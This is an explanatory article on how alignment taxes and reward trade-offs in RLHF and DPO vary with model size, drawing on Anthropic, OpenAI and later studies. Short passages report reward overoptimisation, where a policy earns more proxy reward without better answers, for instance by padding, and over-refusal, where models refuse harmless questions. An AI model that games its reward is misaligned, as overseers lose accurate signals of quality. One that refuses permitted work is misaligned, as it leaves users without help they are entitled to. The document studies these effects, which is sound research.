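# How alignment taxes and reward trade-offs change with model size

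## What are an alignment tax and a reward trade-off, and how are they measured?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and researchers have compared models with a few million parameters to models with hundreds of billions. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then train it again on far less data to act as an assistant. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2021) describes the goal of this second stage, alignment training, as making the model helpful, honest and harmless.

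Alignment training can make a model worse at tasks such as reading comprehension or programming, and this loss of capability is called an alignment tax. Developers also have to turn "helpful" and "harmless" into a numerical reward, which creates other trade-offs. Rewarding one aim can work against the other, and a model can learn to earn more reward without writing better answers.

Model size matters here because much alignment research uses small models, while the models people rely on tend to be large. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) warned in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

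### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

After its initial training, a model only continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models with 405 billion (405B) parameters respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The untuned Llama 3.1 names George W. Bush, then continues with fragments about gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3, which had alignment training, gives his name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

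The classic way to get from the first behaviour to the second is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) established the standard version, which OpenAI used to turn its older model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The method has three steps.

First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, which are good answers to prompts. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

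Next come comparisons. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. From these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a second language model that outputs a single number for a response instead of more text. (Anthropic's papers call it a preference model.) The gap between two scores translates into a probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

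$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers either one is 50%. A gap of 1 raises the probability for the higher-scoring response to about 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to give high probability to the choices people made. The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and researchers have to put scores from reward models of different sizes on a common scale before comparing them. The labels are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

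The last step trains the assistant itself, which goes by the name of policy from here on. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts the parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. No person judges these responses. What the algorithm maximises is usually

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

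where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started as. The second term is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved. To compute it, take the responses the policy now writes, work out how many times likelier each has become since the start, take the logarithm, and average. An unchanged policy scores zero. If every response it writes has become about 2.7 times likelier, the divergence is 1 nat, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

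The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and without a restraint the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring responses. The value used varies a lot, though. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001 and suspected they could have dropped the penalty. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set it to zero in most of their runs, where they used KL divergence only to measure how much optimisation had taken place.

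Lambert describes RLHF as now one part of a longer training process, alongside instruction tuning (imitating good answers, as in the first step above) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from checking whether an answer is correct, for example in mathematics. Comparing a model before and after the whole process therefore mixes any alignment tax with the gains from training on reasoning.

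### Two other ways to use preferences

In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes $n$ responses and the user keeps the one with the highest reward-model score, without changing the policy's parameters. Researchers usually compute its KL divergence with the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives about 1.8 nats for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares this formula with the exact divergence and presents cases where the exact value levels off while the formula's value keeps rising. Gao and colleagues caution that KL divergence is suitable for comparisons within one method but not between best-of-n and reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence to get the same improvement.

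Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective above and note that its best possible policy has a known mathematical form. Turned around, that form expresses the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

The extra term cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. This leaves an ordinary training loss that makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. Because the policy is also the reward model, researchers running a size sweep, an experiment that repeats one recipe on several model sizes, cannot enlarge one and hold the other fixed.

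### What the tax measures

Ouyang and colleagues applied the phrase "alignment tax" to a drop they saw after RLHF. Their models scored lower than GPT-3 on several public tests, among them two of reading comprehension and one of translation from French. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write the definition as a subtraction:

$$\text{tax} = \text{score before alignment training} - \text{score after}$$

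If a score falls from 70% to 66%, the tax is 4 points. If it rises from 70% to 72%, the tax is −2 points, which Anthropic's papers call an alignment bonus. Assistant training could raise a test score because, as the untuned Llama above suggests, a model can have an answer and still fail to give it in a form the test accepts. Part of a bonus may therefore come from presenting answers better rather than from new ability.

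Choosing which scores to subtract is harder than subtracting them, and because studies choose differently, their alignment taxes measure different things. Ouyang and colleagues used raw GPT-3 as the baseline. Sun and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, so their tax is the performance lost to additional safety training only. Askell and colleagues were able to measure a tax without retraining, by testing each model with and without a 4,600-word prompt made up of fourteen conversations with a well-behaved assistant. They used the same prompt at every model size, and also trained models to behave as if the prompt were there.

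Test format can also obscure a tax. On Lambada, a language test where Askell and colleagues saw a small tax, formatting changes moved scores much more than the alignment prompt did. A tax can also have several causes. The obvious one is forgetting, where new training overwrites old skills, but Sun and colleagues also list badly chosen data, a badly specified objective, poorly calibrated refusals (a model that refuses too readily loses points on questions it could have answered), optimiser settings and the sensitivity of the benchmark.

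### Three separate trade-offs

The alignment tax is a trade-off between capability and alignment, but the aims of alignment can also conflict with each other. If someone asks for help planning a bank robbery, the most helpful answer would be harmful, while an assistant that refuses everything is harmless but useless. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that a reward model trained mainly on one kind did much worse than chance on the other. Researchers measure this conflict in a policy by scoring it on both aims and checking whether training that raises one score lowers the other. When these aims conflicted, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first during training, but asked their labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

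A mismatch between proxy reward and gold reward is a different problem from a conflict between people's aims. The proxy reward is the score the policy trains on, and the gold reward stands in for true quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models true quality as something no one observes. Training can raise the proxy reward while the gold reward stalls or falls, a stage called overoptimisation.

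The true reward can't be observed directly, so Gao and colleagues used a model's scores in its place. They treated the scores of the 6B reward model from InstructGPT as the true, or "gold", reward and used that model to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller reward models on those labels to act as proxies, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores as they optimised against a proxy. This is cheap enough to repeat many times, unlike human labelling. However, the gold reward is itself the output of a model, and people might disagree with it.

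As another check, Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained the policy against the first model and looked for the point where the two models' scores diverged. They note that both models may make the same errors. For DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model to check, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measures quality by how often GPT-4 prefers the policy's answers to those in the dataset.

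The three drawbacks can occur separately. For example, if a reward model scores longer answers higher, a known bias in RLHF, the policy may learn to pad its answers. Its gold reward can then fall even if its exam scores and its refusals of harmful requests don't change.

### What grows, and what stays fixed

"Larger" can refer to the policy, the reward model, or the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters but used only 6B reward models. Gao and colleagues mostly fixed the policy at 1.2B and varied the proxy reward model from 3 million to 3B parameters. They varied the amount of preference data separately. Aouad and colleagues focused on the amount of data, using up to 300,000 comparisons, with a 70B gold reward model and proxies of 0.6B to 4B.

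Bai and colleagues trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, every policy trained against the same 52-billion-parameter reward model. In another, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. Only the first set isolates the effect of policy size, because if larger policies do better in the second, the cause could be either the policy or the reward model.

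Most studies of model size apply the same training recipe at every size and compare the resulting models. This shows how much performance a model of a given size loses under that recipe. But the recipe may suit some sizes better than others. Almost all of Bai and colleagues' preference data came from 52B models, so the text generated by small policies differed from the text the reward models were trained on. Using the same recipe also doesn't ensure that the resulting models are equally safe.

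A second design fixes the result and lets the training vary. Researchers pick a safety test and a tolerated failure rate, then train each model until it meets the target. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a single-author preprint, proposes measuring either the capability each model loses, which is the alignment tax at a fixed safety level, or the training data or compute it needs. Canale reports finding no earlier paper that measured this burden directly. One reason is probably that the design requires training and testing each model repeatedly. The two designs can overlap. Canale's pilot, for example, applies one training method to models from 0.5B to 72B parameters and measures how much of that training each model needs.

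### An example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are made up. Researchers give a small and a large model the same alignment training and test both models before and after it. Each test question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. After the training, the researchers also check how many harmful requests each model refuses.

| Invented case | Before | After | Tax | Share of above-chance score lost | Harmful requests refused |
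|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40% | 34% | 6 points | 6 of 15 points (40%) | 95% |
| Large model, same recipe | 60% | 63% | −3 points | none (gain of 3 on 35) | 70% |
| Large model, trained further | 60% | 58% | 2 points | 2 of 35 points (6%) | 95% |

The raw tax is 6 points for the small model, while the large model has a bonus of 3 points. The raw figure understates the small model's loss, because only 15 of its 40 points were above what it would score by guessing. It lost 6 of those 15 points, or 40%. The same 6-point loss would be 17% of the large model's points above guessing.

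The bonus could easily be due to chance. On a test of 1,000 questions, a rise from 60% to 63% is only about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent samples.

The recipe brought the small model's refusal rate to 95% but the large model's only to 70%, so the comparison measures their taxes at different levels of safety. If the large model were trained further until it also refused 95%, its score in this invented example would drop to 58%, turning its bonus into a tax of 2 points. That is still less than the small model's tax, but it would be wrong to conclude from the first two rows that alignment training makes large models more capable. If the large model had instead ended up safer than the small one, the same-recipe comparison would have made its tax look too large relative to the small model's.

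A small model might reach a fixed target of 95% only by refusing nearly everything, including harmless questions, or it might never reach the target. In either case, there is no meaningful tax to report for that model.

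## Did alignment training hurt small models and help large ones?

In Anthropic's early experiments, alignment training lowered the scores of the company's smaller models on most tests and raised those of its two largest. Both of its comparisons across model sizes used models with 13M, 42M, 197M, 810M, 2.7B, 13B and 52B parameters, each roughly four times as large as the one before. Every model was first trained on 400 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

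It is less clear whether the large models had learned anything new. Results from 2026 comparisons are also more mixed on how the alignment tax changes with model size.

### A prompt in place of training

Askell and colleagues began with the mildest intervention they could think of, the 4,600-word prompt. Two of them wrote its fourteen conversations with little polishing, before the team had built any tests. In these conversations, the assistant never has to refuse a dangerous request.

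A prompt this long takes up much of the 8,192 tokens that the models could process at once, and the computer has to process it again for every conversation. Training a model on the fourteen conversations would avoid both problems, but it has a different effect from putting them in the prompt. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with counting. A model given the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt will predict 64 next, but a model trained on that sequence won't predict 64 at the start of a new text, because it has only learned that such sequences exist.

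They wanted a model that behaves as if it had just read the prompt, and they got it with a method they call context distillation:

1. They took samples of text, half from the initial training data and half from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and placed the prompt in front of each.
2. They ran the 52B model over these texts. At each position they stored the 50 likeliest next tokens and their probabilities.
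3. They removed the prompt and trained models of all seven sizes to reproduce the stored probabilities.

In symbols, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is the text that follows it, $p_0$ is the original model with the prompt in view and $p_\theta$ is the model in training, which never sees the prompt. The 52B model supplied the target probabilities for every size. A distilled 42M model is therefore imitating how a model over a thousand times larger responds to the prompt.

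To look for a tax, the team used two programming tests. HumanEval gives a model the first line of a Python function and a description of what it should do, then runs the finished function to see if it works. The version of QuixBugs used here is very similar. All the models had received extra training on Python code. With the prompt, the smaller models did significantly worse on both tests, while the 13B and 52B models did noticeably better. Askell and colleagues guess that the prompt confuses small models.

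When they added the prompt of fourteen conversations, they also rewrote each problem as a conversation in which the assistant's answer opens with a claim that it has tested the function and knows it to be correct. Code that follows such a claim on the internet is probably better than average, so a model that is good at picking up cues from context might write better code for that reason alone. The small models' drop in performance could likewise come from the conversational format as much as from the prompt. The experiment can't separate the two effects because it changed both at once.

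Lambada, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, gave a different result. Both the prompt and context distillation imposed a small alignment tax with no clear dependence on model size, and even the 52B model got no bonus.

The prompt's benefits also grew with model size. The researchers wrote about 200 pairs of responses to test whether a model prefers the more helpful, honest or harmless one, and the prompt improved larger models' results more. It also made models' continuations of toxic openings less toxic, with the larger reductions from the 13B model upwards. So the large models gained more alignment from the same prompt and lost less capability on code. Comparing models at equal safety would probably have favoured the large ones further.

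A prompt is a light touch, though, and Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive alignment methods might still come at a cost.

### RLHF on the same seven sizes

Bai and colleagues tried the more intensive method in 2022. They started with context-distilled models and applied reinforcement learning directly, without first training them to imitate human demonstrations, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. They first trained the reward models to predict which Stack Exchange answers and Reddit comments people had voted up, and which Wikipedia edits other editors had reverted as vandalism, and then trained them on Anthropic's comparisons.

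Most of the results are based on about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. For reinforcement learning, the team used 137,000 prompts from these conversations and had a large model write another 369,000.

They then gave the models seven language tests:

- MMLU, which has exam questions from many subjects
- Lambada
- HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest continuation of a short scene
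- OpenBookQA, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, which are all science questions
- TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself

They ran each test zero-shot, meaning that the model sees only the question, and few-shot, meaning that several solved examples come first.

In zero-shot evaluations, RLHF lowered the small models' average scores and raised those of the 13B and 52B models. Bai and colleagues call the small models' alignment taxes "severe". In few-shot evaluations, the two large models scored about the same with and without RLHF.

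The paper puts the boundary between tax and bonus at about 10B parameters. This figure is only approximate, because the average changed sign somewhere between 2.7B and 13B and there were no models between those sizes.

Both large models beat their untuned versions on six of the seven zero-shot tests, but not on TriviaQA. One plausible reason is that the other question-and-answer tests provide answer options, while on TriviaQA the model must word its own answer, which is then checked against a list. A model trained to answer like an assistant may give the correct answer in words that aren't on the list. However, Lambada doesn't provide options either, and the large models still beat their untuned versions on it.

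That gain on Lambada is odd given the 2021 result, where the prompt and distillation slightly lowered scores at every model size. RLHF may have more than made up the loss. But Lambada scores are so sensitive to formatting that a change from a loss to a gain between two studies deserves little weight.

### Code as a test of side effects

Anthropic's crowdworkers rarely discussed programming with the models, so the comparisons contained almost no code. Programming was therefore a useful test of whether training for conversation damages an unrelated skill. Bai and colleagues applied the usual RLHF to models that had already had extra training on Python.

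Alignment training again made small models worse and large ones better on HumanEval. The team left out the 2.7B model because they could not train it stably, so there are no results between 810M and 13B. The model size at which alignment training starts to help is therefore even less certain for code.

The researchers tested the 52B model further because reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, so the comparison could depend heavily on how much randomness is allowed in sampling. They tried ten combinations of sampling settings for each model and kept the best. They also varied the number of attempts and measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. The RLHF model scored higher than the untuned code model from $k = 1$ to $k = 100$.

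When Bai and colleagues gave the untuned code model a short prompt describing a helpful assistant, with a few example conversations that included some code, it moved slightly ahead of the RLHF model. They describe the gains from RLHF as modest. They also tried prompts that contained buggy code, which usually lowers the quality of what a model writes next, and found that RLHF did not help there.

### How much of the pattern comes from the set-up

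Nearly everything the models were trained on in the 2022 sweep came from 52B models, including the target probabilities for distillation and the responses that crowdworkers compared. Bai and colleagues suggest this may be one reason the small models did badly.

The 52B data can't fully explain why small models did worse on tests after RLHF, because the training also made them better assistants. Crowdworkers preferred the responses that policies more than fifty times smaller than 52B gave after RLHF to the ones they gave before. Finding out how much the 52B data contributed would require collecting comparisons from each size's own responses and repeating the sweep.

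Training settings may also have affected the results. The small policies were harder to stabilise in a related set of runs, and an unstable run could damage a model in ways that better settings would avoid. The team says it had little experience with reinforcement learning on large models and had done only basic searches for good settings.

The layout of the multiple-choice questions also affects the scores. The researchers listed all the options before asking for the answer, and found that this raises the scores of large models and lowers those of small ones. They also found that it makes performance appear to jump suddenly at a certain size, which they call arguably misleading. The layout affects models with and without RLHF, so it doesn't create a tax by itself. But it can push small models towards the score they would get by guessing, where differences of a few points mean little. It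 may also favour a large model that RLHF has made better at following a layout, even if the model doesn't know more.

Tests that score fixed wording can give misleading results at every model size. After RLHF, a model concentrates its probability on fewer phrasings, so the exact phrase a test scores may have become unlikely. When Bai and colleagues measured gender bias, their RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as the untuned ones to complete "The CEO was a" with a gendered word, so the team had to redesign the test. On a benchmark that scores fixed phrases, a similar change can look like lost knowledge.

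These problems cast more doubt on the claim that small models lose ability than on the claim that large ones keep theirs. The 52B model had the most suitable data and the most favourable layout, and its scores held up. The 2022 sweep could not show whether a 1B model would lose as much under training designed for its size.

### New ability, or easier access to old ability?

If the 52B model really did improve, alignment training might have given it new abilities or made it more likely to use abilities it already had.

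The few-shot scores suggest that RLHF made existing abilities easier to access. Solved examples show an untuned model what kind of answer the test requires. If RLHF had added knowledge or reasoning skill, some of the gain should have remained when both models had the examples. The gain disappeared, as one would expect if RLHF and the examples had much the same effect. The prompted code model also supports this explanation, since a prompt changes no parameters and a few short conversations seem unlikely to teach much programming.

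The pass@k result doesn't show that RLHF added new ability. The untuned model still hadn't caught up with the RLHF model after 100 attempts, though it should find the same solutions with enough attempts if RLHF only made them more frequent. But with a prompt, and no change to its parameters, it did better than the RLHF model at many values of $k$, so the right context was enough to bring the solutions within its reach.

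Bai and colleagues argue that a truly helpful model should do as well without examples as an untuned model does with them, since an instruction should be enough. They say their own models were very far from this. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, RLHF closed a little less than half the gap.

They also suggest a way to draw the line, while conceding that the question may be ill-defined. During much of RLHF training, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Some simple mathematics explains why. Suppose training has changed the policy by a small amount $\delta$. The KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so near that point it grows with $\delta^2$. The starting policy was not already at a maximum of the reward, so the reward grows with $\delta$. Hence

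$$\text{reward gain} \propto \delta \propto \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

Bai and colleagues conjecture that a policy still on this line selects among behaviours the original model already had, which would mean that most of their training added no new behaviours. The derivation shows only that the policy has changed little. Small changes in probability across the many steps of a long answer could in principle still be enough for a model to sometimes solve a problem it never solved before.

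### Does an alignment bonus make alignment free?

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, an online essay from 2024, uses the 2022 results to argue more broadly that alignment can make AI systems more capable. It points out that all the major AI companies have adopted RLHF, including some that seem to care little about alignment, and that GPT-4 is far more useful than its untuned version.

Readers raised several objections. One doubted that the harmlessness half of the training contributes anything to capability. This reader argued that if the people comparing responses had rewarded only helpfulness, the model would probably have been at least as capable, and it would have refused less. Bai and colleagues have some evidence for this, since crowdworkers who judged helpfulness alone preferred models trained only to be helpful. But the crowdworkers were judging conversations, so their preferences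 don't show whether harmlessness training lowers exam scores.

Another reader proposed a different baseline, the capability a company would have gained by spending its alignment money on capability directly. By that measure, there is an alignment tax whenever alignment work improves capability less than the direct spending would have. According to a further reply, alignment research could improve capabilities on average even if a safe and very powerful AI remained harder to build than a dangerous one.

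The essay answered that some methods inherently improve both at once, and that RLHF is the best example. It acknowledged that this doesn't make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI.

Both sides can be right because they use different baselines. The 52B model had a bonus on most zero-shot tests compared with the same model before training, but it may well have had a tax compared with a model that got equally good helpfulness training and no harmlessness training. The first comparison shows that aligning a large model beats releasing it raw, which few developers would now consider. Only the second is of much use to a developer deciding how much harmlessness training to include.

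### What later models show

Companies that release their models openly often publish the untuned version, called the base model, alongside the finished assistant, so outsiders can compare the two at several sizes of one family. But companies rarely disclose exactly how they turned the base model into the assistant, and that training now covers much more than alignment. None of the 2026 studies below repeats the Anthropic design, which used one RLHF recipe and the same seven language tests at every size.

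*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Zeng et al., 2026) compared 14 such pairs from the Gemma-4, Ministral-3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families, with sizes from 3B to 35B parameters. The tests were agent tasks, in which a model has to act over several steps. In BFCL and ACEBench the model must call software tools correctly, and in WebShop it must find and buy a particular product on a simulated website. Each model got up to 128 attempts at every task.

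A base model hasn't learned the format these tests require for tool calls. The researchers wrote a simple adapter that lists the tools, explains the format and turns the model's text into commands, but contains no solved tasks. Without it, six of the eight base models scored zero on BFCL. The adapter raised the average success rate of the eight from 5.6% to 15.6% on one attempt, and from 15.2% to 49.1% within 32 attempts. A good part of what looks like missing ability in a base model is a problem of format, much as the few-shot results of 2022 suggested.

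On a single attempt, the finished assistants were generally ahead, and this includes the small ones. So the old pattern of a tax below 10B did not recur on this measure. Given more attempts, however, the base models caught up and often overtook them. The largest Gemma-4 model, with 31B parameters, shows how on WebShop:

| Gemma-4 31B on WebShop, 128 attempts per task | Base model | Finished assistant |
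|---|---|---|
| Solved on every attempt | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Solved on some attempts | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

The base model solved 87.6% of the tasks at least once in 128 attempts, and the assistant solved 56.0%. Training therefore lowered the model's pass@128 score by 31.6 points, but it raised the score on a single attempt.

An invented example may help show how both can be true. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving any task on each attempt, so its chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is $1 - 0.95^k$. Training turns it into an assistant that always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half. With one attempt per task, the assistant solves 50% of the tasks and the base model solves 5%. With 14 attempts, the base model solves slightly more than the assistant, and with 128 it solves nearly all of them, while the assistant still solves 50%.

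Larger base models overtook their assistants after fewer attempts. On WebShop, the 4B Gemma-4 base model had not caught up with its assistant after 128 attempts, but the 31B base model caught up after about three. Oh and colleagues saw a similar trend in the other families. They suggest that larger models have a greater variety of workable approaches, so training that concentrates on a few of them gives up more. Larger base models may also overtake sooner simply because they are more likely to succeed on each attempt. In the invented example, raising the base model's chance per attempt from 5% to 20% lowers the crossing point from fourteen attempts to four, with no change in the assistant.

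This is close to the reverse of what Anthropic found. Training helps a small model at almost any number of attempts, but it hurts a large one when someone can make several attempts and tell which one succeeded. This also seems to conflict with the 2022 result for the 52B code model, which kept its lead through 100 attempts. Two differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Anthropic's RLHF involved almost no code, so it had little chance to narrow the range of programs the model would write. Bai and colleagues also looked for the best sampling settings for each model at each number of attempts, whereas Oh and colleagues used one setting per test for both versions. More randomness makes an assistant more likely to succeed at least once in many attempts but less likely to succeed on the first, so the choice of setting may explain part of the gap.

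The headline measure in the 2026 paper needs some care. Oh and colleagues measure the benefit that a model gets from retrying. Write $p_k$ for its success rate within $k$ attempts, and $\bar{p}$ for the average of $p_1$ up to $p_{K-1}$. With a limit of $K$ attempts, the benefit is

$$S = \frac{p_K - \bar{p}}{1 - p_1}$$

and their "sharpening tax" is this figure for the base model minus the figure for the assistant. At 128 attempts it was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model and test. But a positive value doesn't mean that the base model solved more tasks. An assistant that solves every task 90% of the time is better at every number of attempts than a base model that solves every task 5% of the time, and it would still show a positive sharpening tax, because it hardly needs to retry. The paper acknowledges that the measure mixes lost solutions with faster success. The points where the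 base model overtakes are the stronger evidence.

Another weakness is that one of the four Gemma-4 models has 26B parameters but uses only about 4B at a time, so it doesn't fit neatly into a ranking by size. The researchers also used only one category of BFCL tasks, because the comparison between base model and assistant can reverse between categories.

The cause is clearer in one of the paper's experiments, which used PPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The model's success rate on one attempt rose from 20.7% to 46.5%, but its success rate within 128 attempts fell from 76.6% to 55.0%. When the training was adjusted to sample more randomly on puzzles the model kept failing and less randomly on those it had mastered, it reached 61.1% on one attempt and 69.7% within 128. Most of the drop within 128 attempts was therefore avoidable, at least at this size, which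 suggests that the size trend in the released models partly reflects how companies currently train them.

### Costs in predicting human text

Some losses appear only in tests of how well a model still predicts what people write or do. In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that after RLHF, their code models were worse at predicting the text of answers on the programming site Stack Overflow, though better at telling popular answers from unpopular ones. They attributed the loss to the change of goal, since RLHF no longer trains a model to predict text.

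Two papers from 2026 track this kind of loss across model sizes and find different trends. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) measures how far models fall short of professional authors in the uncertainty of their writing. It defines the alignment tax as the assistant's shortfall minus the base model's, and it tests every size of a family on the same stories. Among base models, the shortfall barely changed with size, and the main ratio differed by at most 0.13 between the smallest and largest model of a family. Among assistants, that ratio differed by 0.26 to 0.82, and the tax shrank steadily as models grew. This matches the direction Anthropic found, although here the tax shrank without becoming a bonus.

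*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) tests how well models predict human behaviour. Base models beat their post-trained counterparts in almost every direct comparison, across families and sizes, and the best model was the 72B base version of Qwen2.5. The gap between base model and assistant was wider in newer generations of Qwen than in older ones. This loss probably matters to researchers who want to simulate survey respondents, though it may not matter to a company selling an assistant.

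All of these comparisons share a problem with the 2022 sweep: a training recipe may suit one model size better than another. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 51 training methods on Qwen 2.5 models, using the same data, optimiser and learning-rate schedule throughout, and found that the ranking of methods changes with model size. A sweep that uses a single method can therefore show a tax at one size and a bonus at another partly because of the method chosen.

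## Which capability costs remain in large models?

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested InstructGPT at 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters and found that plain RLHF lowered scores on several public tests at every size, usually most in the largest model. In the same year, Anthropic reported an alignment bonus at 13B and 52B.

The table gives the alignment tax on five of these tests, calculated from the published scores. SQuADv2, DROP and QuAC consist of questions about a passage, and HellaSwag is the scene-completion test that Anthropic also used. Each prompt began with several solved examples. Negative values are bonuses.

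| Tax in points, with solved examples | Plain RLHF: 1.3B | 6B | 175B | RLHF with pretraining text: 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 10.8 | 10.0 | 17.8 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| DROP | 3.8 | 3.0 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| QuAC | 4.2 | 1.2 | 9.4 | −3.4 | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| French to English | 9.7 | 5.5 | 13.4 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| HellaSwag | 2.0 | 0.6 | 3.2 | −0.9 | −1.7 | −2.9 |

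After plain RLHF, the 175B model translated worse than the 6B model. When the prompts contained no solved examples, the 175B model again had the highest alignment tax on every test except HellaSwag.

The right half of the table shows OpenAI's remedy. During reinforcement learning, the researchers kept training the policy to predict ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data. What they maximised was

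$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

where $z$ is a piece of pretraining text and $\gamma$, which they set to 27.8, controls how much that text counts. For every response the policy wrote, it also trained on eight pretraining examples, which doubled the training time. Labellers liked the resulting assistants about as much as the ones without the mix.

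At 175B, with solved examples, the mix removed all of the alignment tax on SQuADv2, QuAC and HellaSwag and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation. Without examples, the recovery was more uneven, and the model still lost 4.5 points on SQuADv2, 4.6 on translation and 12.3 on DROP, where it had started at only 27.5.

A heavier KL penalty did not fully restore the 1.3B model's scores on DROP and SQuADv2, though it looks like the simpler remedy because it keeps the policy near its starting point. Ouyang and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 2.0, a hundred times their usual value, and the reward fell a good deal. One likely reason the scores did not fully recover is that the penalty only measures change on customers' prompts, so it barely constrains how the model performs on a reading test.

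### Why OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed

Much of the disagreement could come from the choice of tests. Most of Anthropic's tests were multiple choice, while four of the five in the table require the model to write its answer. DROP and the other reading tests score the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. If the reference is "25 to 44" and a model writes "Ages 25 to 44 came second", it gets about two thirds of full credit. An assistant may therefore lose points for adding words even if it reads just as well, and something similar may have happened to Anthropic's large models on TriviaQA.

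Wording can't be the whole explanation, though. Plain RLHF lowered the 175B model's SQuADv2 score by 17.8 points even when the model was given solved examples, which show how short the answer should be.

HellaSwag is the only one of Anthropic's seven language tests that OpenAI also ran. Without solved examples, the 175B model lost 3.8 points on it after plain RLHF but gained 2.6 after RLHF with pretraining text. OpenAI's final recipe, which included that text, therefore improved a large model's score on the shared test, as Anthropic's did. In RTE, another of OpenAI's tests, models answer yes or no to whether a conclusion follows from a passage. After plain RLHF, and without solved examples, the 1.3B model lost 4.7 points, while the 6B model gained 9.1 and the 175B model gained 14.1, which matches Anthropic's pattern. However, RTE has only 277 questions, and with solved examples the 6B model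 lost almost 10 points.

The training also differed. OpenAI's 175B policy learned from a 6B reward model, about 1/29 its size, while Anthropic's reward models were never smaller than the policies. The 175B policy also got less tuning, because the team had only enough compute to try two learning rates for its reinforcement learning. Either difference could have made the largest model's capability losses unusually large.

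The SQuADv2 results are some evidence that the reinforcement learning step is to blame. OpenAI also tested models trained only to imitate the contractors' demonstrations. On SQuADv2 without solved examples, these models' tax shrank with size, from 15.1 points at 1.3B to 12.1 at 6B and 6.6 at 175B, while the tax after plain RLHF grew from 6.6 to 11.2 to 20.6. On DROP, however, the imitation models' tax also grew with size.

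The KL penalty probably doesn't explain the disagreement. OpenAI's coefficient of 0.02 was twenty times Anthropic's, which should have protected its models better. (The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the force of the penalty also depends on the scale of the rewards.)

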